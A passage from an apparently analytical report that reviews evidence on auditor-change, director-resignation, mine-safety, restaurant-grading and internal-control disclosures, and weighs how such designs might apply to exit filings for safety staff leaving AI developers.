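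The timing of the dismissal did help predict restatements. Companies that dismissed their auditor in the third or fourth quarter of the financial year, or during the audit work after year-end, were roughly 40 percent more likely to restate later. Companies almost always choose their auditor early in the year, so a later dismissal means they changed their minds within months. Burks thinks the most likely cause is a growing dispute about possible errors in the accounts.

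Earlier researchers had suggested instead that a new auditor who starts late has too little time to learn the business. Burks and Stevens concluded that undisclosed conflict with the old auditor fitted the evidence better. If that is right, companies that dismissed their auditor late in the year should have reported more disputes, but they did not. The risks of restatement, material weakness and delisting were generally higher the later the dismissal came, while the share of companies disclosing anything negative stayed flat.

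The effect of timing is modest. If 10 percent of companies that dismiss their auditor early later restate, a 40 percent increase makes the rate 14 percent for late dismissals. With 600 early dismissals and 400 late ones, 116 companies would restate, and 56 of them (48 percent) would have dismissed their auditor late. Among the 884 that didn't restate, 39 percent would have dismissed late. A late dismissal therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The timing is still more useful than the company's own account, and the company can't avoid revealing it.

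The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the research, which covered 3,976 dismissals from 2001 to 2012, a late dismissal roughly doubled the odds of a restatement, according to CFO. The published estimate is smaller but is in the same direction.

Burks says the disclosures failed to forecast restatements because they were "so inconsistent and uncommon". If only 2 percent of 1,400 companies had disclosed a dispute, that would be 28 companies. At a 10 percent rate of restatement, about three of them would restate, and if disputes doubled the risk, about six would. Chance alone could produce either number, so the added risk would be hard to detect. A frank disclosure may therefore still be a real warning. The study is stronger evidence that a company's denial of any dispute should not reassure readers.

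It also doesn't show that the disclosures ever worked better. The earlier sample began in 2001, when companies had already been filing under the 1988 rules for more than a decade. The SEC's complaint in 1978 suggests that evasion was already common four years after the first major amendment.

The companies that changed auditors latest in the audit cycle disclosed the least. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* (Kim, Mande and Son, 2023) examined auditor resignations and dismissals between 2003 and 2017. About 10 percent happened after the financial year ended but before the auditor issued its report. Changing auditors at that point is disruptive because the new firm has to take over an unfinished audit.

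These companies carried more risk of lawsuits, accounting errors and business failure than companies that switched earlier. In their first year with the new auditor, they were more likely to announce a restatement or to receive a warning that they might not survive. Yet they reported the fewest adverse events in their filings. Companies that switched in the fourth quarter reported more, and those that switched in the first three quarters reported the most, so the riskier groups disclosed less bad news.

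Share prices fell more when a company switched auditors during the audit, so investors seem to have picked up something the disclosures left out. Some of these switches may have been innocent, since Kim and colleagues allow that a company may sincerely believe its auditor has misunderstood the business. But a company with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it.

### Resignation or dismissal

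Item 304 requires companies to say whether an auditor resigned or was dismissed. Auditors have little reason to give up a healthy client, so investors treat a resignation as bad news, and earlier studies found that lawsuits, control problems and delistings often followed. But Burks and Stevens report that companies label the vast majority of changes as dismissals, which are harder to interpret. The proportion varies, and Accounting Today reports that auditors resigned in about 40 percent of changes between 2003 and 2005, when some firms were giving up public clients because of new regulation.

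A company can also influence whether its auditor's departure is labeled a resignation or a dismissal. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) points out that a company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss the auditor first. An auditor may also resign on friendly terms after giving plenty of notice. Between these two cases, the dismissal would be the worse sign, although investors would probably react more strongly to the resignation.

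Some auditor changes are neither resignations nor dismissals. When the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, surveyed companies about how their last auditor change began, 55 percent said the company had started it, 17 percent said the auditor had, and 20 percent called it a mutual decision. Among small companies, 32 percent called it mutual. Item 304 has no category for mutual decisions, so these companies had to pick a label that didn't match their own account. People also leave jobs by agreement, and a rule that let an AI developer report only "resigned" or "dismissed" would misclassify those exits in the same way.

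Investors can learn more from whether the company has a replacement ready. A company with a new auditor lined up can report the departure and the appointment together, while one without has to file twice. Lynch (2008), as described in the 2018 paper, found that share prices fell by an average of 2.28 percent, relative to what was otherwise expected, on the day a company reported a departure without naming a successor. The fall was 2.86 percent for resignations and 1.06 percent for dismissals. When a single filing covered both events, there was no significant reaction.

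The paper's tests linked bankruptcy risk to a resignation combined with two filings, but not to either feature alone. The number of filings is informative because it reflects whether the company had a replacement auditor, which is hard to fake. Similarly, the most useful detail about Chloé Bakalar's departure from OpenAI was that the company had no plans to replace her directly.

### Two companies that disclosed more

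Kim and colleagues' opening example is Suffolk Bancorp, a bank that dismissed the accounting firm Grant Thornton in January 2012, after the bank's financial year had ended but before the firm had finished its audit report. The bank disclosed a disagreement about how its managers calculated part of the allowance for loan losses, the money a bank sets aside in case borrowers don't repay. It said this disagreement was not the reason for the dismissal.

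Item 304 worked as the SEC intended. It required Suffolk to disclose the dispute, so a reader could find out what it was about and see that the bank had changed auditors at the most suspicious time of year. But the rule let the bank describe its own motives, and nobody outside the bank could check its statement that the dispute and the change were unconnected.

Blue Wave Group was far more forthcoming, but only after SEC staff sent it a comment letter in 2010 asking why it had dismissed its auditor. Blue Wave replied that the firm had misled it about its expertise and lacked "the work ethic that the company felt was needed". It said its main contact there had been "an associate still in school, not a seasoned professional". It also gave examples of the partner being difficult and unhelpful, and said it had kept the firm longer than it wished so that its annual report would not be late.

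This account is one-sided and blames only the auditor, but it contains claims the auditor could have rebutted, such as the contact's status and the partner's conduct. Item 304 would have allowed Blue Wave to include them in its original filing. A direct question from someone who could follow up drew more detail than the standard form normally does.

One reply can't show that most companies would answer so freely, and a company with something to hide might have sent a bland letter. Burks and Stevens still think questions would achieve more than another rule change. They suggest that the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, should regularly ask about dismissals in their reviews. SEC letters to companies normally concern the financial statements.

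### When the auditor writes the statement

In the UK, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 originally required the departing auditor of a quoted company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, to write a statement of the circumstances connected with its departure. The auditor of an unquoted company could instead declare that there was nothing shareholders or creditors needed to know. A company that receives a statement of circumstances must send it to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can do so if it finds that the auditor is using the statement to needlessly publicise defamatory material.

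Parliament narrowed the duty in the Deregulation Act 2015. Auditors of "public interest" companies, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, must still give their reasons whenever they leave. Auditors of other companies need not do so if they leave at the normal end of their term. They are also exempt if all their reasons are on a short list of routine ones, such as the company no longer needing an audit, and they have nothing to bring to the attention of shareholders or creditors. This should remove many empty statements and make the others easier to find. It also lets an auditor of a smaller company avoid explaining a dispute by waiting for its term to end.

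Section 519 removes the main weakness of the American letter by requiring a British auditor to give its own reasons, instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a company that may have given none. But the evidence that auditors use this opportunity is thin. Dunn and colleagues (1999), quoted in the 2018 paper, found that "very few auditors" used their resignation letters to report problems that shareholders and creditors should know about. Their study predates the 2006 Act, and the low number could partly mean that few of the companies had problems. The study also doesn't show whether the rare warnings came true.

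Burks told CFO that auditors typically keep quiet about a client's accounting problems, even after the client has fired them, to protect their reputation for confidentiality. An auditor that publicly criticises one client may find it harder to win others. A safety researcher who hopes to work for another AI developer is in a similar position, and has no accounting firm to share the legal risk. Letting the departing person write the statement makes candour possible but does not reduce these risks.

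## Director and executive resignations: the closest precedent

Departing directors and executives resemble departing safety researchers more closely than departing auditors do, because they are individuals rather than firms with other clients and their own lawyers. American public companies must report many of these departures under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. Directors sit on the board, which oversees a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. When a director leaves, what the company must report under Item 5.02 depends on whether the director left because of a disagreement, which is almost the same question an exit filing would address.

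### When a company must explain an exit

Until 2004, a company had to disclose a disagreement with a director only if the director left because of it, described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. The SEC then took that decision away from directors. Item 5.02(a) now requires disclosure whenever a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's "operations, policies or practices", as long as an executive officer knows about the disagreement. It also requires disclosure when a director is removed for cause.

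Ana Brandt, a fictional director of Halden, the chip maker from the earlier examples, resigns because the board won't investigate a suspicious payment. Halden has four business days to report the date of her resignation, her committee seats and a brief description of the circumstances that its managers believe caused her to leave, even in part. If Brandt has written to Halden about those circumstances, Halden must file what she wrote, even if she doesn't ask. It must show her its own account no later than the day it files, and let her reply in a letter saying whether she agrees. Halden then has two business days to file her reply. Brandt is in a better position than a departing auditor, because Halden must publish her original complaint as well as her response to its account.

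The duty depends on what Halden's managers know and believe. If Brandt keeps her reasons to herself, Halden has nothing to describe. If its managers sincerely believe she left because of her health, they can leave out the dispute. A company can also drop a critic at the end of her term. Under SEC staff guidance, deciding not to renominate a director does not require a Form 8-K, but the company must file one if she responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election.

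Under Item 5.02(b), companies must report the departure of their most senior executives but don't have to explain it. The rule covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and any other "named executive officer", a group that depends mainly on pay. The SEC had proposed requiring reasons for these departures too, but dropped the idea after companies and others objected. They said that disclosing an illness would embarrass the officer, that an officer who disputed the stated reason might sue for defamation, and that publicising a quarrel between two officers about strategy would interfere with normal decision-making. AI developers could raise all of these objections to an exit rule. The last would be the hardest to accommodate, because a quarrel between two managers about releasing a model is what an exit filing is supposed to reveal.

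### Whom the rule covers at Anthropic

Item 5.02 has covered Anthropic's directors and a few of its executives since the company's shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Krishna Rao's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), a form on which insiders report their share dealings, lists him as chief financial officer. The board also includes Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, whose appointment Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

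The table shows what Anthropic would have to file if people in these positions left.

| Hypothetical departure | Must Anthropic report it? | Must Anthropic explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liddell resigns from the board over a disagreement that an executive officer knows about | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| Liddell resigns from the board for another reason | Yes | No |
| Rao resigns as chief financial officer over a disagreement | Yes | No |
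| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, resigns over a disagreement | Ordinarily no | No |

Dario Amodei is both Anthropic's chief executive and a director. If he stepped down as chief executive over a dispute but stayed on the board, Anthropic would have to announce the change but wouldn't have to explain it. The rule would cover a head of safety who was not a director only if that person was a named executive officer, and Anthropic still wouldn't have to give a reason.

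Anthropic's structure adds another gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Item 5.02 covers the directors that the trust elects but not the trustees, so a trustee could resign over safety without Anthropic having to report it. But if a director elected by the trust resigned because the board had ignored a safety warning, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement, which is the closest existing law comes to requiring an exit filing from an AI developer.

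### Four disclosures among 3,825 resignations

Companies almost never report that a director left over a disagreement. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov (2024) collected 54,404 Form 8-Ks that large US companies in the S&P 500 had filed between 2016 and 2024. They identified 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies attributed only four of these, about 0.1 percent, to a disagreement.

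The true rate for directors is higher because the four are companies rather than individual directors. Six directors left Williams Companies together in 2016, four left Bio-Rad Laboratories in 2017, and one each left PG&E in 2020 and Walgreens in 2022, all over disclosed disagreements. Counting all 12 directors triples the rate to 0.3 percent, but this is rough because Eckstein and Granov describe the 3,825 as filings in one place and resignations in another.

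The total also includes executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to disclose. If half of the 3,825 were executives, the 12 directors would be about 0.6 percent of the remainder. Eckstein and Granov included executives because they wanted to know how much shareholders learn when any senior person leaves. But a drafter measuring compliance with Item 5.02(a) needs a figure for directors alone.

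The choice of companies probably lowers the rate further. The sample includes only companies that were in the S&P 500 when the researchers collected the data, so it leaves out those that had gone bankrupt, shrunk or sold themselves to a rival by then. Boardroom disputes are likely more common at those companies. An earlier study of independent directors, who have no job or other close tie with the company, found disclosed disagreements in about 1.6 percent of resignations between 2004 and 2012. Eckstein and Granov also estimate a rate of about 5 percent from older research by Marshall, but this is almost certainly too high because they divided 278 disputes from 1994 to 2006 by the number of resignations they could find from only 2001 to 2006.

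These rates don't show how many disputes companies concealed. If 1 percent of the 3,825 resignations involved a disagreement that the company should have disclosed, the four disclosures cover about a tenth of those cases, and if 10 percent did, they cover about a hundredth. Eckstein and Granov argue that few people give up a prestigious, well-paid board seat unless something is wrong. But many directors retire, and the study has no independent count of disputes to compare with the filings.

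The researchers also found that 293 of the 500 companies used at least three terms for departures, such as "resign", "retire" and "not stand for re-election". They suspect that companies vary the wording to soften bad news, but the terms have different meanings, and a company that lost several people in eight years might use all three accurately. Their comparison of departures with appointments is more informative, because companies described new directors' careers and qualifications at length but often gave departing directors only a sentence or two.

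Even this limited disclosure may be an improvement on what companies disclosed under the rule before 2004. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) describes a sample of 168 resignations over disputes between 1995 and 2006, which Agrawal and Chen had compiled from Form 8-Ks. More than 42 percent of them, or about 71, came in the last two years, compared with about 97 in the previous ten. Closer scrutiny of boards after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s may explain some of the increase, but the timing suggests that companies disclosed more disputes once the director no longer had to request it.

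### Disputes that came out later

Eckstein and Granov looked for resignations where later news reports contradicted the company's filing. Their best-known example is Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook who had been on its board since 2005. In February 2022 the company, by then called Meta, reported that he would not stand for re-election and mentioned no disagreement. According to reports the next year, he had told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the board that Meta was too focused on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, and complacent about its main social media business.

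If that dispute contributed to Thiel's departure and Meta's managers knew it, the company should have described it. But news reports in 2022 said he was leaving to help candidates aligned with Donald Trump in that year's elections. He may have had both reasons. Meta's duty depended on what its managers believed at the time, which an outsider can't learn from the filing.

Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in September 2018, less than a month after starting. He cited no concerns about the company's leadership or financial reporting. CNBC then reported that he had left after concluding that Elon Musk and others weren't listening to him about a plan to take Tesla private. Eckstein and Granov call this an improperly disclosed resignation, but even if CNBC's account was accurate, Item 5.02 didn't require Tesla to explain why Morton left, because he was an officer and not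 a director. He is still a closer parallel to a safety researcher than Thiel is, because he was an employee with specialist responsibilities who reportedly felt that the chief executive was ignoring his advice.

Hewlett-Packard did break the rule. Its directors had been investigating leaks from their meetings, and in 2006 they decided to ask one director to resign. Another, Thomas Perkins, objected strongly and left. The company reported his departure without disclosing the disagreement, and the SEC brought proceedings against it in 2007. Under SEC staff guidance, which PwC reproduces, a dispute over how a board handles an alleged leak now counts as one about the company's operations, policies or practices. There was a similar long argument about what counted as a disagreement with an auditor. Penalties for this offence alone remain unusual. Eckstein and Granov found that the SEC mostly punishes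 poor disclosure of resignations either lightly or as part of a larger case.

### What happened after vague reasons and sudden exits

Researchers can also test a stated reason by checking how the company performs afterwards. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this for independent directors in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*. They found that directors were more likely to resign if their company was about to perform badly or if they had stronger reputations. The directors' stated reasons tended to be harmless and impossible to verify. Share prices fell when the resignations became public, but generally not by enough to reflect the poor performance that followed, probably because the reasons sounded innocent.

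In another version of the study, Bar-Hava and colleagues report that companies had worse results before and after the resignation when the reason was ambiguous, unverifiable or missing. A vague reason was therefore a mild warning sign (a likelihood ratio above 1), presumably because some other directors gave reasons that readers could verify.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz ignored directors' stated reasons for leaving and looked only at whether each departure was surprising. According to Gocek's (2017) summary for investors, *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, their study covered 16,497 directors at 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010. They built a statistical model of how long directors usually stay, in which reaching the age of 69 was especially important. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75 percent chance of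 staying.

Most departures were predictable, which weakens Eckstein and Granov's argument that directors seldom leave without a dispute. A significant minority were unexpected. Companies that lost a director unexpectedly tended to have worse operating results and share returns, and the poor returns lasted for a year after the announcement. They were also more likely to restate their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits or suffer an extreme fall in share price.

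Fahlenbrach and colleagues concluded that directors were leaving because they saw trouble coming. To check whether losing a good director had itself harmed these companies, they looked at directors who had died in office. If the loss of a director caused the trouble, companies should also have struggled more after these deaths, but they did not.

Gocek criticises the study for relying on a model instead of reading what companies wrote or interviewing the directors. That criticism is less persuasive if directors hide their reasons, as Bar-Hava and colleagues found. A more serious limitation is that the results hold only on average, so one surprise departure doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The researchers also accept that some of these directors may have left because they disagreed with company policy.

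A regulator would struggle to copy this method for safety staff. Retirement makes many directors' departures easy to predict, but AI researchers tend to be young and can change jobs at any time, so fewer of their departures would stand out. According to Gocek, several surprise departures close together were a worse sign than one. To apply that to the three exits from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, a regulator would first need to know how often people in those jobs normally leave.

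### Letters that gave readers something to check

Some filings under Item 5.02 have been very informative. In 2005 a director of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit college company, resigned with a four-page letter describing the problems he had seen while on the board, and the company filed the letter with its Form 8-K. *Director Resignations* (2005), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, had by then found about ten filings under the new rule that disclosed a disagreement.

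The same post shows how quickly lawyers began to standardise the others. It recommended saying when there had been no disagreement, and called filings "helpful" if they added a reason such as other opportunities, age, health or personal reasons. It also suggested training directors in "the art of drafting resignation letters". The advice was sensible for honest companies, whose silence might worry investors needlessly, but any company could use the same phrases to hide a dispute. A director who knows the company must publish her letter can also write a bland one, or resign in person and write nothing.

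In 2024 all seven independent directors of the genetic testing company 23andMe resigned together. They objected to chief executive Anne Wojcicki's plan to buy the company and take it private. Corporate Board Member's *Seven 23andMe Directors Resign* quotes an earlier letter in which they told her the offer was no higher than the current share price and "lacks committed financing". She had said she would oppose any other deal, and she and her affiliates had enough votes to overrule the board. Shareholders could compare the offer with the share price themselves and ask whether she had the money.

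Andrew Dahl, a director and employee of the biotechnology company Zivo, used his right of reply to dispute the company's account of how he left. Zivo sent him its draft Form 8-K in 2022, on the last day for filing, and Dahl complained in his letter that he had only a few hours to review it and consult a lawyer. He wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed before anyone asked him to resign, and that he had only just learned that the board was treating the dismissal as for cause. He also said he had been waiting 36 business days for the minutes of the 4 January board meeting.

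Readers of Dahl's letter learn that he and the company disagreed about the order of events, and that there are minutes that might settle it. They don't learn what he was alleged to have done, because he didn't know. A right of reply is less useful if the company controls the documents and the person leaving has only an afternoon to answer.

In each of these cases, the most useful information came from the people leaving, as it did at the four S&P 500 companies. Steven Shulman wrote that Walgreens had kept him out of parts of its board's work because it did not consider him independent. Dominique Mielle wrote a letter objecting to PG&E's choice of a particular consulting firm. Williams also filed a letter with its report. At Bio-Rad, four directors resigned in protest but sent no reply. The company referred only to disagreements about "executive personnel and corporate governance matters",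 without saying which executive or decision they objected to.

These letter writers may also have had less to lose than most people who leave. Dahl had already lost his job, and the 23andMe directors left as a group, so none of them could look like a lone troublemaker. Their letters are also the ones that attracted attention, so they don't show how often a right of reply produces a useful letter.

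By the time some companies disclosed a dispute, the public already knew about it. The Wall Street Journal reported the resignations at Williams a day before the company filed, and California's governor had publicly demanded a new board at PG&E. Eckstein and Granov say this makes the filings less informative. But Mielle's objections had received little coverage, so her letter added information even though the public knew the board was leaving.

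### Why directors stay quiet

Directors often depend on other boards for future work. According to Eckstein and Granov, Marshall found that directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85 percent of their board seats over the next five years. Some of that loss may have come from their association with a troubled company rather than from speaking out, since directors of companies involved in fraud also lose seats. But Eckstein and Granov cite other research in which directors who dissented while still on the board later gained more outside positions, possibly because companies value private dissent but avoid directors who resign publicly.

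Directors also have financial and personal reasons to keep quiet. A director with shares in the company loses money if her letter makes the price fall. She may also do business with the company, or have friends on the board who would face lawsuits and questions from regulators because of the letter. A safety researcher with vested stock is in a similar position.

The law can also make resigning risky. In two cases in 2013, courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, allowed shareholders to sue directors who had resigned from troubled companies. At Puda Coal, three independent directors discovered that the chairman had apparently taken most of the company's assets. They resigned without suing to recover the assets, which left him as the only director. The judge criticized them for leaving the company "under the sole dominion" of a man they believed had betrayed it.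 At Fuqi International, some directors resigned in explicit protest at how managers handled an internal investigation, but the court treated them the same as those who left quietly.

Neither ruling found the directors liable, because both came at an early stage of the case. The rulings concern the decision to abandon a company, so they give a worried director as much reason to stay as to keep quiet. Speaking out adds to the risk mainly by drawing attention to what the director knew and when. A safety researcher who isn't on the board has little reason to fear this kind of lawsuit and would probably worry more about breaching a confidentiality agreement.

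Concern for reputation sometimes leads directors to speak out instead. Dewally and Peck studied 52 outside directors whose resignations were reported in the press between 1990 and 2003. Half said they were too busy, and half criticised the company or left in circumstances that suggested conflict. The critics were often finance professionals who had served on the audit or pay committee of a company with weak results and signs of inflated profits. Staying silent could have made them look responsible for the accounts. In the six months after these resignations, the companies changed managers more often and their shares beat the market. A safety researcher whose name is on a model's published test results could feel the same pressure to speak if the developer misrepresented those results.

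## Design features that kept some filings informative

Candid resignation letters are rare because few directors are willing to quarrel in public. Some disclosure laws depend less on candour, either by requiring a number, a grade or a finding that an outsider can test, or by having someone other than the company ask the questions or write the text. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these designs, though mostly for events far more common than a resignation over safety.

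### Counts instead of narrative

The Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010 requires public companies that operate mines to tell investors about safety. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), their regular reports must cover violations, orders, citations, legal actions and deaths. They must also file a Form 8-K after certain orders from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, including imminent danger orders, which inspectors issue for particularly serious breaches.

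The SEC requires separate figures for each mine, so a company can't hide a dangerous mine in a good average. The company also has little room to choose its wording, because federal inspectors issue the citations and the company only counts them.

Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied the law's effect on safety by comparing mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. The inspectorate already published the same records on its website, so the filings made the facts more prominent but gave investors no new ones. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the law reduced citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* adds that the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so a drop in inspections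 would not explain the fall in citations. Productivity also fell by 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked and not just what they recorded.

The pressure probably came from investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. The median share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company had filed a Form 8-K.

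The timing leaves some doubt about the effect of the new reports. The law took effect in August 2010, four months after an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which was owned by a public company, Massey Energy. Comparing the two groups of mines accounts for changes that affected the whole industry, but investors and inspectors may have put extra pressure on public companies for reasons unrelated to the reports.

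Requiring organisations to publish numbers has changed their behaviour even where readers could do little with the information. Jin, an economist who studies disclosure, reports in an essay for The Regulatory Review that large water utilities cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent after a law made them publish contaminant levels, although their customers could seldom switch to another supplier.

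Counts are unreliable when the organisation can choose which cases they include. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that public report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because hospitals became choosier about their patients. Under the mining rule, operators leave out citations issued to independent contractors, so a company could similarly lower its count by contracting out dangerous work. The mining counts can also overstate the danger because they include citations that officials later reduce or cancel, according to The National Law Review.

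The yearly figures on departures and written objections suggested earlier for AI developers would have the same weakness. A developer would control the job titles that determine who counts as safety staff, and the numbers would be small. If each member of a 60-person team has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a normal year, nine or more will leave by chance in about one year in seven.

### Grades that people see when they choose

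In November 1997, a television station in Los Angeles used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display in their windows a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had visited for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grade cards, hygiene scores did not affect a restaurant's revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Because higher scores could mean either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, they checked hospital records. Admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20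 percent relative to the rest of California, which suggested that the kitchens were cleaner.

Restaurant grading became the leading example of a disclosure rule that worked. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grades after the study appeared, and people cited its illness figure in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found another explanation. In the mid-1990s, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at a single egg farm. Illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced the cards. In 1998, the first year of the cards, the reported salmonella rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. The researchers applied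 the original method to the rest of Southern California and found the same apparent benefit in counties that had not changed their grading rules. The benefit in Los Angeles disappeared when they used those counties as the comparison.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California, and suggested that the cards might have helped neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994. They added that inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed benefit appeared across the region within the first quarter of 1998.

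Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger argument in this exchange. Nobody in it challenged the findings on revenue and inspection scores, but without the illness result, the higher scores could reflect more generous grading by inspectors.

Ho's *Fudging the nudge*, which drew on more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. If almost every restaurant has an A, the grade's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so an A barely helps diners distinguish clean restaurants from dirty ones.

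Voluntary grades have a different problem, which is that restaurants may withhold even good ones. From 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their grades. Jin reports that only 57.6 percent of inspections led to a grade being posted online, and that 48 percent of the restaurants that withheld theirs had received an A. Under the unravelling argument described earlier, every restaurant with an A should have posted it.

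People also need to see a grade when they are making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. Adding an alert to the pages of the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9 percent and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert.

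Grades suit things that officials inspect repeatedly by the same standard. A resignation happens once, and people would disagree about what a good grade for it meant. Leslie made a similar point about health insurers in a Stanford GSB article (2005), warning that customers want different things and that insurers might chase the grade even if it rewarded the wrong behaviour. Researchers deciding where to work would be best placed to use a grade for AI developers, but they would learn more from knowing what a dispute was about.

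It would also be hard to show that such a grade made AI safer. Ho and colleagues planned to use hospital admissions as the outcome in a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but admissions varied so much that even a 20 percent effect would have been difficult to detect. Serious AI accidents are far rarer than food poisoning, so an effect on them would probably be even harder to detect.

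### A yes-or-no finding that someone else tests

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of American public companies to state each year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also test the controls and give its own opinion. Managers who find even one material weakness (a serious gap in the controls) cannot call the controls effective.

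Companies can still describe a weakness in their controls vaguely, but they must state whether the controls are effective, and the auditor may contradict them. Bedard and Graham (2011) used audit firms' own records and found that auditors, rather than the companies, had detected about three-quarters of the control problems that companies had not fixed by the end of the year. If the law had relied on companies alone, many of these problems would probably have gone unreported.

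Companies' answers also correlate with the reliability of their accruals, which researchers can measure separately. Accruals are the estimates that make up the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies that reported control problems had less reliable accruals. When auditors confirmed that a company had fixed its problems, its accruals became more reliable relative to those of companies that had not fixed theirs.

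The flaw in these filings is that some companies wrongly report no weakness in their controls. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts and whose weak controls had contributed to the errors. Only a minority had disclosed the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share declined over time. Companies with a large audit firm were less likely to have disclosed it, so hiring a well-known firm to test the controls doesn't guarantee honest disclosure.

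An admission of weak controls can therefore be much stronger evidence than a clean report. Suppose 30 percent of companies with weak controls admit it, and 2 percent of companies with sound controls report a weakness by mistake. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 15. A clean report comes from 70 percent of the weak companies and 98 percent of the sound ones, a ratio of about 0.7, so it should reassure readers only slightly.

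An exit filing could use this design if it covered facts that an auditor could check. For example, an auditor could search a developer's records to see whether Mara Lind had objected in writing to the release of Model K, but could not test whether she left for that reason. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 might do this checking, although a developer could keep objections out of its records by encouraging staff to raise them in person.

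### Questions from the regulator

Blue Wave gave a frank account of its auditor only after SEC staff asked for one. As mentioned earlier, when one company receives a comment letter, competitors that receive none also tend to add detail, so a regulator can improve filings without writing to every company.

In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies that had not received an SEC comment letter revised their risk factors more the next year if the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers had received one. These companies added more company-specific detail after letters to the industry leader. The researchers measured that detail by removing wording that was general or common to the industry and examining what remained. Companies whose disclosures became more specific were then less likely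 to receive a letter about their new filings.

The effect depends on the letters being published, so that a company's lawyers can read a rival's letter and see what SEC staff no longer accept. Copying can then spread a higher standard as well as empty wording. Bills and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in the goodwill notes of companies that shared an audit office. (Goodwill is the premium a company pays over the value of the identifiable assets when it buys another business.)

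Some of these revisions might have happened anyway. SEC staff may question an industry leader about a risk that is growing for every company in the industry, and that growth alone would give the others good reason to rewrite their warnings. The study also measured changes in text, so it doesn't show that investors made better decisions.

Staff who question companies about one subject can miss problems in another. Mayew (2020) found that SEC staff were more likely to miss an error in a company's financial reporting when their comment letter asked about its dealings with countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Letters about other risk factors did not have this effect, but a regulator with a fixed number of staff still has to choose its questions. As noted earlier, staff may also come to accept an industry's standard wording.

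Because there would be few exit filings and few developers, a regulator could question every filing instead of a sample, and each developer would probably read every letter. But the regulator would need another source, such as the person who left, to know whether a fluent answer was complete.

### Text written by an independent expert

Having an independent expert write the disclosure might prevent boilerplate, and the UK tried this with audit reports. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, had complained that boilerplate reports were "failing to communicate the auditor's work and insights", according to FM magazine's *UK auditors finding innovative ways to increase audit report transparency, says FRC* (2015). In June 2013 it announced that auditors of many listed companies would have to describe the risks of material error that had most affected their audit.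 These risks differ between companies, so an auditor could no longer use one text for every client.

In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), the FRC reviewed 278 second-year reports. It welcomed a trend towards more precise descriptions of risk but said that innovation had slowed since the first year.

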